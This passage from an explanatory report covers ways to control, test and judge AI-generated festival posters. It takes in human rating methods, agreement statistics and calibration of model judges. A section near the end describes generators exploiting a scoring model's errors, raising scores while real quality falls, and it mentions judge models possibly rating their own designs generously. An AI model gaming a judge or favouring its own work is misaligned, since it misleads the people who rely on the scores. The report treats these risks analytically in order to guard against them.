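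The time saving is based on one illustrator's own logs of two different books, made six years apart, and excludes the time spent building the software. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the style settings from the benefit of using an image model at all. Separating them would have required Kawa to have a third book made with the same model but without the reference works.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) did make that kind of comparison in *DesignerlyLoop*, a study of a tool meant to let designers correct a language model's reasoning without starting again. The designer lays out a project's goals and constraints as a diagram. Double-clicking on one part opens a second canvas, where the designer enters a question and the model writes a chain of reasoning steps. The designer can rewrite, delete, reorder or regenerate any step and send the result back to the main diagram, where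 it can guide later requests. If one step wrongly stated that the festival's audience was mostly teenagers, for instance, the designer could correct it and keep the others.

Twenty designers each worked on the same problem twice, for 30 minutes with DesignerlyLoop and 30 minutes with a comparison tool. The comparison tool had the same language model and a similar diagram, but no editable chain of reasoning. Half of the designers started with each tool. The results were as follows:

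| Measure | DesignerlyLoop | Comparison tool | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, rated by the designers | 16.2 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Quality, rated by the designers | 3.99 | 3.11 | Yes |
| Quality, rated by experts | 4.05 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Novelty, rated by experts | 5.10 | 4.79 | No |
| Mental load, rated by the designers (lower is better) | 9.4 | 11.8 | No |

The experts saw a much smaller improvement in quality than the designers did. Their average scores differed by 0.27 points, while individual scores had standard deviations of more than a point. The designers were producing concepts, not finished designs, and some warned that the branching could slow a task that needs a quick decision.

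The controllability rating measures how much control the designers felt they had, not whether their edits changed the output as intended. The model writes the visible steps on request, so they may not describe how it would otherwise have reached its answer. Editing them can still be useful because the edited text becomes part of the model's input.

### Testing whether a setting works

Hauhio (2024), in *Enhancing Human Creativity with Aptly Uncontrollable Generative AI*, proposes measuring control by counting outputs. The user states a goal before generating anything, produces a series of outputs and then marks which ones meet the goal and which are valuable. Stating the goal first matters because people may otherwise adjust it to suit what they got. If A is the set of all outputs from the session, G the set of outputs that meet the goal and V the set of valuable ones, then:

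- control coefficient = |A ∩ G| / |A|
- value coefficient = |A ∩ V| / |A|
- meaningful control coefficient = |A ∩ G ∩ V| / |A|

Suppose the festival's designer wants a forest lit by lanterns and generates 50 images. If 30 show such a forest, 20 are good enough to use and 15 meet both conditions, the three coefficients are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30.

The other five usable images are good but show something the designer didn't ask for. Hauhio argues that such surprises can make people more creative, because someone who sees an unexpected but valuable result may change their goal. A tool that allows this while still responding to guidance is "aptly uncontrollable". Surprises could be welcome when the designer is looking for ideas for the 40 posters, but in the 960 ad images they are usually mistakes.

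Hauhio proposes the coefficients without measuring any real tool and notes that they depend heavily on the goal and the user's skill. A score therefore describes a particular person using a tool for a particular task. It also covers a whole session, so it doesn't show which setting is at fault.

The festival could adapt the idea to test a single setting. The designer writes down the intended change and what must stay the same, changes the setting for a batch of designs, and counts how often only the intended change occurs. This version is a rule of thumb that no study has validated.

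| Change | Intended result | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a darker sky | The sky is darker | Lettering, logos and the performer's face |
| Lock the layout and vary the colours | The colours differ between candidates | The position of every element |
| Raise the minimum logo size | Every logo meets the new minimum | The wording, and enough space to read it |

For example, the designer might ask for a darker sky on 20 posters. The sky gets darker on 18 of them, but on 9 of those the lettering changes too. The request has therefore worked on 9 of the 20 posters (45%), although counting darker skies alone would give 90%. The designer should also redraw the 20 posters without the request, since some skies might get darker by chance.

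A batch of 20 gives only a rough estimate. A result of 9 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 66%. Even 20 successes out of 20 can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 14%, or roughly 130 faulty images among the 960 ads. A short test is good at exposing a bad setting, but a setting that passes still needs automatic checks on the full run.

### How configuration fails

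Some settings have no visible effect when another setting is off or at zero. The lamp project had separate settings for the number of ribs and their curvature. In a system like that, changing the curvature does nothing when there are no ribs. A poster system could have the same fault if it offered a slider for outline thickness while outlines were switched off. The software could prevent this by hiding inactive settings.

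Other settings have an effect, but users can't find the combination that expresses what they want. *Balancing Automation With Designerly Autonomy* (Süner-Pla-Cerdà, 2026) used 105 questionnaires, 34 recorded workflows and 18 interviews to study how industrial designers use AI. The designers' most prominent problem was conveying their intentions, especially once they had a clear idea of the design. They rewrote prompts, supplied sketches and reference images, adjusted settings and moved files between platforms, which cancelled out much of the benefit of using AI. They wanted to edit part of an image in detail without describing the whole image again.

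They also wanted tools that remember their preferences. This would save designers from repeating instructions, but it can narrow the search. Suppose the festival's designer starts with ten metal bands and keeps choosing dark posters. The system then offers mostly dark posters for a folk singer, the designer picks one of them, and the stored preference for dark posters grows stronger. The designer may not notice that brighter posters have almost disappeared.

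The contrary candidate in the knitwear system is one remedy, and the designer in that session said "the antagonist is good to have there". The system also replaces some candidates when the population becomes too uniform. For the festival, a simpler precaution would be to clear the learned preferences before starting on each new act.

Adding more controls can also make a system harder to use. Four settings with five values each have 625 combinations, and ten have almost 10 million, so nobody can learn by trial and error how ten settings interact. Participants in Süner-Pla-Cerdà's study asked for precise control but also wanted a large central workspace with little clutter. Uusitalo and colleagues found that setting up the lamp's parameters could distract from designing the lamp.

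The festival's designer could start with a locked layout, a range of colours and one control for the amount of variation. If the designer keeps wanting a change that these can't produce, the organisers can add a setting for it and test that setting on 20 posters before relying on it.

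## Using people to judge the output

Even with well-tested settings, the system will produce more posters than the festival can print, so someone has to choose. A human evaluator can check the posters against standards that most competent people share, such as whether the date is readable from across a street. They can also apply personal taste, such as preferring hand-drawn posters to photographs. Two reviewers can disagree about taste without either being wrong, but if they disagree about whether the date is readable, one of them has probably made a mistake.

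### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists who study creativity have long had to score work that no formula can score. Their best-known solution is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile began to develop in the late 1970s. It defines a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, set out five requirements:

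- The judges know the field and have roughly equal experience of it.
- They work alone, and nobody trains them or gives them criteria.
- They rate the works relative to one another, not against the best work ever made in the field.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order.
- If the task is new, they also rate technical quality and, where appropriate, aesthetic appeal. This shows whether they are using "creative" to mean more than "well made".

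Researchers then check how reliable the panel is. With n judges and an average correlation of r between any two of them,

reliability = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

By convention, a reliability of 0.70 or higher is acceptable, and the researchers can then average the ratings. Reliability rises with the number of judges, even if they agree with each other no more closely. If the average correlation between judges (r) is 0.25, five judges have a reliability of 0.63 and ten have 0.77. High panel reliability therefore doesn't show that any one judge is reliable.

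*A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015) tested the Consensual Assessment Technique on graphic design. Sixteen professional designers rated the creativity of two sets of 30 student works, one made only from type and the other from pairs of images. For each set, eight judges received standard instructions, and the other eight were also told to ignore technical execution and aesthetic appeal. Reliability for the two sets was 0.73 and 0.75 with the standard instructions, and 0.82 and 0.80 with the extra ones. The improvement is small for groups of eight, but the instruction is easy to add.

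By the formula above, a reliability of 0.73 with eight judges means that two designers' ratings correlated at only about 0.25 on average. Even a reliability of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36. Two pilot studies had reached reliabilities of only 0.56 and 0.69. Jeffries suspected that their works were too similar in quality, so he chose works that ranged from poor to excellent. A festival shortlist of ten polished posters would be more like the works in the pilots.

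Hennessey and colleagues recommend judges whose expertise matches or exceeds the makers', but a very large gap can cause problems. In one study they describe, students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity between the works each student had made, while professional artists did not. Information about the maker can also change the scores. Judges who were told the artists' ages gave higher ratings than judges who weren't, even when the ages were false, so the festival's reviewers shouldn't know which posters the designer edited by hand.

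### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how well several people's rankings of the same designs agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose five people rank four posters from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the ranks for each poster add up to 8, 11, 14 and 17. If the group had no overall preference, every poster would have a sum of 12.5. The first step is to square each poster's distance from that average and add up the results:

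S = (−4.5)² + (−1.5)² + 1.5² + 4.5² = 45

With m people and n designs, and no tied ranks,

W = 12 S / (m² (n³ − n)) = (12 × 45) / (25 × 60) = 0.36

If all five people had given the same ranking, the sums would have been 5, 10, 15 and 20, S would have been 125 and W would have been 1.

A W of 0.36 represents less agreement than it may seem. The average rank correlation between pairs of people is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), which is 0.20 here. Five people who ranked the posters at random would have an average W of 0.20, and would reach at least 0.36 about 15% of the time. The festival therefore shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a single W from a small panel, and should compare values only between panels of the same size.

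### The Human Creativity Benchmark

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how professionals judge AI-generated designs. In the study, 28 professionals from 13 countries judged landing pages (the web pages that people reach from an ad), desktop apps, ad images, brand images and product videos. The work covered three stages: ideation, which looks for a direction; mockup, which develops it; and refinement, which makes specific corrections to a nearly finished design.

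Four AI models each produced one design for each of 93 prompts. For each prompt, the evaluators saw all six possible pairs of designs, without the models' names, and picked the design they preferred in each pair. They then rated every design from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (whether it did what the prompt asked), usability and visual appeal, and explained their judgements in writing. Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments.

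Evaluators agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. They also agreed about obvious faults such as illegible text. One ad image received usability scores from 2 to 5 and visual appeal scores from 1 to 4. One reviewer called it "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement changed from stage to stage, but not in the same direction for every kind of work. The values of Kendall's W for two of the domains were:

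| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

For ad images, evaluators' attention moved to things that people can check, such as typography, which rose from 3% of the themes in their comments at ideation to about 34% at refinement. For landing pages, one model won 80% of its comparisons at ideation. By refinement, all four models made acceptable pages, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4, and evaluators increasingly chose by personal preference. Evaluators agreed least at the mockup stage.

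People seem to agree when some candidates have visible faults and others don't, so agreement doesn't necessarily increase as a design nears completion. At refinement, designs with the top usability score finished among the best two of four 84% of the time, compared with 10% for designs with the lowest score. When every candidate is usable, people choose by taste. The models in the study date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so people would choose by taste more often.

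The models' ranking also changed between stages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image won 63% of its comparisons on ad images at the mockup stage but only 39% at refinement, where evaluators criticised its typography and product accuracy. If the festival picked an image model by its first drafts, it could get one that handles corrections badly.

Only about five people judged each kind of work, so replacing one of them could change W noticeably. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers limit the statistical significance of their findings. The data they released also contain 3,174 pairwise choices, not 5,940. Hopkins and colleagues work for Contra, a marketplace for freelance creatives, which benefits if clients believe professional taste is hard to automate. The broad pattern of agreement on faults and disagreement on style is still plausible, because Jeffries found similarly weak agreement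 between individual designers.

At a human checkpoint, one competent reviewer can therefore settle whether a poster is legible, provided they notice any faults, which is harder when faults are rare. Judgments of style depend on who reviews the poster. With five evaluators, the W of 0.293 for landing-page mockups corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.12 between two people's rankings. If one organiser approves posters on Monday and another on Tuesday, some posters will pass or fail because of who reviewed them.

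### Comparing pairs or giving scores

Evaluators can choose between two designs or give each one a score. *UI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of AI tools that build apps, uses only pairwise choices on the grounds that designers interpret rating scales differently. Two reviewers who like a design equally may still give it different scores, such as a 3 and a 4.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared pairwise choices with scores, using the same experts and the same works. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for rankings based on pairwise choices and 0.697 for those based on scores. The experts made about 12 times as many pairwise choices as ratings, but the advantage of pairwise choices remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. *Modeling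 Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that comparisons were faster and more consistent than direct ratings, though its raters judged how well captions fitted images, not how good the images were.

Comparing posters in pairs shows which one is better but not whether either is good enough to print. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by using as fixed points the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, then placing the others around them according to the pairwise choices. The festival could do something similar with a few posters from earlier years that everyone considers barely acceptable, good or excellent.

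The other disadvantage is the amount of work. Comparing every pair among n designs takes n(n − 1)/2 choices, which is 45 for ten posters and 780 for 40. A knockout tournament finds a winner in only n − 1 choices, or nine for ten posters, but it ranks the rest poorly, and a single careless choice can eliminate the best poster.

For large collections, scoring each image is more practical than comparing pairs. Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), in *DISRQAD*, collected at least 13 ratings for each of 14,000 images that software had enlarged. Comparing every pair would have taken almost 98 million choices per person. In a pilot with 50 images, the ranking from ten ratings per image correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from 20. The raters judged how good each picture looked, from "very poor" to "excellent", so a question of style could require more people.

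### The evaluator's workload

Takagi gives 20 generations as the usual upper limit. At 15 candidates per generation, a person would have to judge 300 candidates, which takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each. People get tired and may contradict their own earlier choices. A smaller population reduces the work but gives the algorithm less variety to breed from.

In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues propose keeping a large population but showing the person only a few candidates every few generations. The person picks a favourite, or a favourite and a least favourite. The program then estimates every other candidate's score from its similarity to those picks. This reduced the number of evaluations tenfold compared with a standard interactive algorithm. If the festival showed six posters every fourth generation,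 the person would look at 30 posters over 20 generations instead of 300.

The experiment used a program in place of human participants, on a simple test problem in which a string of 100 zeros and ones is better the more ones it has. Quiroz and colleagues added random errors to imitate inconsistent choices, but a simulated user doesn't get tired. Similarity is also harder to measure between posters than between these strings. Two posters with nearly the same settings can look quite different if one change makes the headline cover the singer's face.

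Other researchers have tried to make each judgement easier or to predict it. In a study of hearing-aid fitting that Quiroz and colleagues describe, comparing two settings at a time took about as many generations as the usual method, but users found it easier. Another team's system used a model of an earlier user's preferences while it learned the current user's, which helped only if the two people had similar tastes. An AI model can also replace the person, as in *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), although the Gemini model used there tended to favour the images it received first.

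Long runs don't necessarily cause fatigue. In *Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML* (2024), people could intervene up to ten times over 35 generations, and fatigue did not seem to be a pressing problem. They were choosing data-analysis methods, not pictures, and one of them spent more than 15 minutes on a single decision. For the festival, this suggests limiting the number of decisions the designer makes rather than the number of generations the software runs.

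### How the candidates shown affect the choice

If people see only some of the candidates, how the system chooses them can influence the result. Walton, Evans and colleagues studied this in *From Metrics to Meaning* with the Genetic Car Designer, a free program in which people help a genetic algorithm design a simple two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. Users can edit cars or pick them from galleries of earlier designs, and the algorithm breeds new designs from their choices.

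Three of the galleries used an algorithm called MAP-Elites. It divides the range of a feature, such as average wheel size, into 12 intervals and keeps the best car found so far in each. The gallery therefore contains good cars of different kinds. A fourth gallery, the control, showed cars picked at random from all those tested.

The field study recorded 808 sessions in August and September 2022. The number of people is unknown, because the program could not detect repeat visitors. In half of the sessions the user just watched. The results differed considerably between groups:

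| What the user did | Average session | Average improvement in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no input | 7 minutes | 124% |
| Used only the editor | 12 minutes | 243% |
| Picked designs from a gallery | 28 minutes | 420% |

Users who picked from galleries made between 15% and 23% of their selections from each MAP-Elites gallery and 9% from the random one, although they spent about as long looking at each. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of which suggestions to show affects how often people use them.

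The evidence that galleries improve the designs is weaker. Users chose whether to open one, and those who did may have been more interested from the start. They also stayed longer, which gave the algorithm more time to improve the car even without their help. Walton and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory study with 12 engineering students, who all started from the same cars and stopped after 40 generations. Nine spent more time in the MAP-Elites gallery than in the random one, but gallery use did not correlate significantly with the quality of the final car. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

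The students' opinions often didn't match their behaviour. Three of them rated the random gallery as better overall but picked more cars from the MAP-Elites gallery. If the festival wants to know which suggestions its designer finds useful, it should record the designer's choices as well as ask for the designer's opinion. Posters also have no score, like a car's distance, to show whether those choices are helping.

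Offering people varied suggestions doesn't guarantee that they will make varied choices. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. In sets that ranged from very sparse to very busy, people chose one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In sets of similar posters, the figure was 34%. The comparison between the two kinds of set is doubtful because four of the eight similar posters were in the middle position and the analysis counted only two. People may also have liked the moderate posters for their own sake, not because of the posters around them.

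The result for the varied sets is still a concern for a festival with 40 acts. If the designer picks the middle option each time, the posters could look alike even though the system offered plenty of variety. Chen and Jiao suggest showing smaller groups one after another, or displaying the extreme designs separately, but have tested neither idea. Bentley points out that designs with terrible scores sometimes contain a brilliant idea, which is a reason to include one or two low-scoring posters among the candidates.

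### A procedure for the festival

The organisers can combine these findings into a procedure, though nobody has tested the combination. They should start by separating questions that have a right answer from those that don't.

| Question | Who judges | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text correct and readable? | One reviewer, after a program has checked dates and logo sizes | Pass or fail |
| Which posters are the most original? | Five to ten people who know poster design, working independently | Scores for a large set, then pairs for the best few |
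| Which poster suits this act? | The designer, with the act's advice | A choice from a few good candidates |

Posters that fail the text check should not reach the panel, because a shared dislike of broken lettering would make the judges seem to agree more than they do. Each judge should see the posters in a different order, without knowing how they were made, and give a short reason for each choice. The festival should tell the judges whether technical execution counts. A panel of five to ten judges is too expensive for every poster, so the festival could use a panel to choose the master layout and leave the posters for individual acts to the designer.

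When judges disagree, their reasons matter more than the average score. Suppose one poster gets scores of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, and another gets five 3s. Both average 3, but two judges love the first poster. If the judges who gave it low scores say the text is unreadable, the designer should fix the text and ask them again. If their only complaint is that a poster for a metal band is too loud, the organisers should record the disagreement and let the designer decide.

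Averaging the judges' ratings makes sense when the poster has to please a broad audience and the judges resemble that audience. It is a poor way to choose all 40 posters, because it favours designs that nobody objects to. The festival can run both versions of an online ad, so it may not have to settle the disagreement there. It can print only one poster per act, so before the judging starts it should name the person who will decide.

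## Using a model to judge the output

A panel of designers can choose the festival's master layout, but it can't review every candidate for 1,000 designs. An automated judge can score thousands of posters overnight, but its scores are useful only if they agree with the judgement of the designers it replaces. Designers often disagree with one another, so we need to know how well they agree before we can interpret how well the judge agrees with them.

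### Checks that need no judge

Before a model judges the design, fixed rules can check some things, such as whether the date is right or the text fits inside its box. If the design has separate layers, a program can read the text and measurements from the file. If it is a single flat image, the program has to recognise the text first and may misread it.

Contrast is a good example of an exact rule. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, define it as

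contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Normal text needs a contrast of at least 4.5 and large text at least 3. White text on an orange background with a luminance of 0.20 has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.25 = 4.2, so it passes in a headline but fails in the small print. Over a photograph, the program has to test the lightest patch behind the white letters.

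*AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists similar rules for interfaces, which three senior designers helped develop. For example, a line should have no more than 85 characters, and an application should use no more than five sizes of type. These are conventions, and a poster may be better for breaking them. The festival should reject a poster with a wrong date or unreadable text, but only flag one with six sizes of type.

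### From a rendered design to a score

*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete automated judge. In its benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, AI agents design apps in Figma from 84 briefs. A program first checks that every required screen exists and none is blank. A model that can read images then receives the brief, screenshots of every screen, a summary of the file's layers and a rubric.

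The rubric has 22 criteria and describes what earns each score. For example, one criterion covers the layout inside a block such as a card or a form. A block whose elements overlap so badly that it is unusable gets 0, and a block with clear grouping and regular spacing gets 3. The model must look at every screen before scoring and penalise a fault twice only if it has two separate effects. For each criterion, it returns a whole number and a short piece of evidence that names the screen, the element and the consequence. The scores add up to a maximum of 53. Three models score every design three times each, and the final score is the average of the nine totals. Other judges choose between two designs or write a critique.

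The judges agreed with designers more often when they used the detailed rubric. When the judges gave each design a single overall score, the higher score matched the designers' blind choice between two designs 65.6% of the time. Scoring six broad qualities raised this to 71.2%, and the full rubric raised it to 76.6%. The models and designs stayed the same, so the rubric probably caused the improvement. It may help less with new kinds of design, because some of its criteria came from faults that designers had found in agents' work.

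### Measuring agreement with kappa

The percentage of matching verdicts can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose the festival's designer approves 80 of 100 posters, the judge also approves 80, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the posters. If the judge's approvals had nothing to do with the designer's, the two would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

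κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, the 80% figure does not show that the judge approved 10 of the 20 posters the designer would reject. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two people.

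### How well judges agree with designers

Four studies from 2026 compared models with people on design or related questions. In *AUV-BENCH*, 44 professional designers rated 1,395 web pages on eight aspects such as colour and layout, with up to three designers per page, and 12 models rated the same pages. *FigmaEval* had designers choose between two app designs for the same brief. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had three experts decide whether each of 43 suggested changes to real websites would help the user. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) had two people and four models rate how similar a model's critique of a photograph was to a human's.

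| Question | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this web page? | Rank correlation of up to 0.57 with the designers' average | Alpha of 0.368 |
| Which app design is better? | Same choice in 76.6% of pairs | Not reported |
| Would this change help the user? | κ = 0.591 for GPT-5.5 | κ = 0.724 |
| How similar are these critiques? | Within one point on 73.0% to 85.9% of pairs | Within one point on 73.6% of pairs |

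The web-page result is better than it looks, because the best models followed the designers' average score about as closely as another designer would. With an alpha of 0.368, one designer's scores would correlate at only about 0.49 with the average of three others. The strongest models' correlations were higher for layout (about 0.62 to 0.66) than for the quality of the wording (0.34 to 0.45). The pages differed a lot in quality, so a model would probably rank ten similar candidates for one festival poster less accurately.

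The app designs were also fairly easy to tell apart. The best of the 11 models that made them won 78% of its comparisons, and the worst won 14%. Two of the three judging models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had also made some of the designs, so they may have scored their own work generously. Opus 5.5 came first with the designers as well, so favouritism can't be the only reason for its high score.

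In the usability study, the gap between GPT-5.5's 0.591 and the experts' 0.724 may exaggerate the experts' advantage. The experts' score matches the agreement they reached after discussion. Before the discussion, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, so an expert working alone might have done no better than GPT-5.5. With only 43 suggestions, the model's kappa could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The suggestions were also written advice, so the result may not apply to posters.

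For the photo critiques, the judges agreed with people about how similar two critiques were, but they disagreed sharply with one another about which would be more useful to the photographer. When the critiques came from two small models, judges chose the model's critique over the human's in anywhere from 9% to 81% of comparisons. No people in the study answered which critique was more useful, so we can't tell which judge was right. For the festival, this suggests relying on a judge more for finding posters that look alike than for choosing the better one.

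### Finding a specific fault

A model that gives reasonable overall scores can still fail to identify what is wrong with a design. To test this, Deng and colleagues planted 1,209 faults, such as uneven spacing or a heading in the wrong size, in 660 web pages. They gave each model the original and the damaged version. The model had to pick the damaged one, name the right categories of fault and mark every affected area without false alarms.

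Claude Opus 5 did best, picking the damaged version about 91% of the time, but it completed all three steps on only 24.7% of the pages. Its success rate was 37% on pages with one fault and under 2% on pages with four to six. Deng and colleagues report no score for designers on this task, so it isn't clear how far below a professional this is. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, which served as a judge in *FigmaEval*.

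Overall scores were even less sensitive. When two Qwen models rated pages before and after the damage, the overall score did not change in about 85% of cases. Many of the faults were mild, but a pass mark based on such a score would let most of them through.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on professional graphic designs, which are closer to festival posters. They moved elements or changed fonts and colours, then had people check whether each change made the design worse. The models fell clearly short of the human labels, and those that reasoned at length before answering had no clear advantage. The reasoning models tested, such as OpenAI's o3, are now more than a year old.

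A wrong critique can do harm if the pipeline acts on it. In *AUV-BENCH*, giving the model Kimi K3 its own diagnosis before it repaired a page raised its success rate by 17 percentage points when the diagnosis was right and lowered it by 17.5 points when it was wrong. The festival should therefore check that a revised poster is better than the previous version before keeping it.

### Learning one designer's taste

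Most judges predict an average opinion, which may not be the festival designer's. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers each compared the same 600 pairs of phone screens, making 12,000 choices in total. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs (κ = 0.248). Their disagreements often reflected consistent tastes. Some wanted sparse screens while others wanted more information in view, and some wanted decorative pictures that others found distracting.

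Even a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual designer's choices at most about three-quarters of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of a small model for each designer, using 360 of that designer's own choices. They also trained one shared copy on all 7,200 choices from the 20 designers. On new pairs, the personal copies predicted the designer's choice 60.2% of the time, and the shared copy 57.5%.

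The advantage is small, but the personal copies needed only a twentieth of the data. GPT-5 also improved slightly, from 57.7% with no examples to 58.9% when given eight of the designer's earlier choices on similar screens. Another designer's choice would have predicted the designer's choice better than any of these judges did. Newer models may learn more from the same examples.

Making all 600 comparisons took each designer about 90 minutes, which was feasible for the festival. At 60% accuracy, the result could help rank the candidates, but it shouldn't be used to choose the poster.

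### What a moderately accurate judge is worth

An imperfect judge can still be useful because it can look at many more candidates than a person can. Suppose its scores correlate at r with the designer's considered opinion, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Choosing the candidate with the highest score out of N then gives an expected gain of

gain = r × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The gain is in standard deviations of the designer's opinion, measured from an average candidate. The factor r appears because a poster that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only r standard deviations better in the designer's opinion.

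| Candidates (N) | m(N) | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.87 |

A judge with r = 0.5 choosing from 16 posters gains 0.88, slightly more than the 0.82 that a person with r = 0.8 gains by choosing from four. Extra candidates help less and less. Going from 16 posters to 64 adds only 0.29 to the judge's gain.

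An r of 0.8 is high for a person. It might describe how closely the festival designer's quick choices match the same designer's considered opinion. A different designer would do much worse, because the agreement in both *AUV-BENCH* and *DesignPref* implies an r of just under 0.4. On the same assumptions, the personal judges in *DesignPref* had an r of about 0.31 and would gain 0.55 from 16 candidates.

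The festival can also use both the judge and the designer. If a judge with r = 0.5 picks its top four of 16 posters and the designer chooses from those, the gain is about 1.3. The gain would be 1.41 if the designer looked at all 16, so using the judge first cuts the designer's viewing by three-quarters and lowers the gain by only about 0.1. This estimate assumes that the judge and the designer make unrelated mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of poster, the gain will be smaller.

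### Optimising against a judge

The calculation treats the candidates as random draws. That is reasonable when the generator makes 16 posters without access to the scores, but not when it trains on the scores or repeatedly revises a poster to raise them. In those cases, the generator searches for designs that score well, including those the judging model scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a poster's real quality and an unrelated error, such as extra points for dense detail. If the score correlates with quality at r = 0.5, the error accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, and so for three-quarters of the winning poster's lead over an average one. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 posters still helps, because quality rises too. But a generator that keeps raising the score will run out of ways to improve the poster before it runs out of detail to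 add. The score then keeps rising while the designer's opinion levels off or falls. The assumption that quality is normally distributed also fails here, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and a poster's quality does.

Length may be one such weakness. When Ghiasvand and colleagues limited the models' critiques to 30–60 words instead of 50–150, the models' win rate against human critics fell by 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the judge. The longer critiques may really have been more useful, but a generator trained on those judges' choices would learn to write more either way.

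A model judge can also reach verdicts similar to people's while weighing different things. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) found in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* that people's overall ratings of AI images depended little on whether the requested objects were present, while ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, depended on this much more. A system optimised for such a judge's ratings would produce images that contain every requested object but might lack the qualities people care about.

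Training on specific faults may be safer than training on a total score. Huang and colleagues planted 20 kinds of fault in app designs, had Claude Opus 5 repair them, and trained a small model on records of the repairs. On new briefs, designers preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 90 of 100 comparisons and the original's in two. The results show that a detailed rubric can lead to designs people like more, but they don't show which training method is better, because the study didn't include a version trained on the judge's scores.

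### Calibrating a judge

Before relying on a judge, the festival should compare its ratings with labels from the person whose opinion it is meant to predict. The procedure below draws on these studies' methods, but the numbers are only suggestions.

1. Collect about 200 posters from the generator the festival will use, with several candidates for each act. Put half of the acts in an adjustment set and the other half in a test set.
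2. Have the designer score every poster without seeing the judge's scores, then score 40 of them again a week later. Have another designer score at least 50. This shows how consistent the designer is and how closely a colleague would agree.
3. Run the judge on the adjustment set, read its explanations where it disagrees with the designer, and rewrite the rubric.
4. Run the judge once on the test set. Compare candidates within each act, because that is the choice the judge will have to make.
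5. Add 20 posters with planted faults and count how many the judge catches. A person should first confirm that each change really is a fault.

Model judges are often too generous. In *AUV-BENCH*, GPT-5.4 scored pages 0.81 points higher than designers did on a five-point scale. Deng and colleagues used the designers' ratings to convert its scores to the designers' scale, which reduced the average error from 0.95 points to 0.61. The conversion also gave the same score to some pages that the model had scored differently, so the rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.51. The festival should use the converted scores for a pass mark and the original scores for ranking.

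Changing the instructions can also help. In the usability study, GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the suggestions that the experts had rejected. When Chowdhury and colleagues told it to be very harsh, its kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48. They measured the improvement on the same suggestions that had revealed the problem, so it may be smaller on new ones, which is the reason for keeping a separate test set.

Even a careful test gives only an estimate. If the judge makes the same choice as the designer in 75 of 100 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 82%. If the judge agrees with the designer about as often as the other designer does, the festival can let it draw up shortlists. If it misses planted faults, a fixed rule or a person has to catch faults of that kind.

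### Signs that a judge has stopped tracking the designer

A judge that passed the test can become unreliable during a run, especially if the generator uses its scores. The designer should therefore score about 20 new posters from each batch without seeing the judge's scores. Half should come from the judge's highest scores and half from the batch at random. Several signs should worry the organisers:

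- The judge's average score rises from batch to batch, but the designer's doesn't.
- The judge and the designer still agree on the random posters but not on the top-scoring ones. This matters most, because those are the posters the festival would print.
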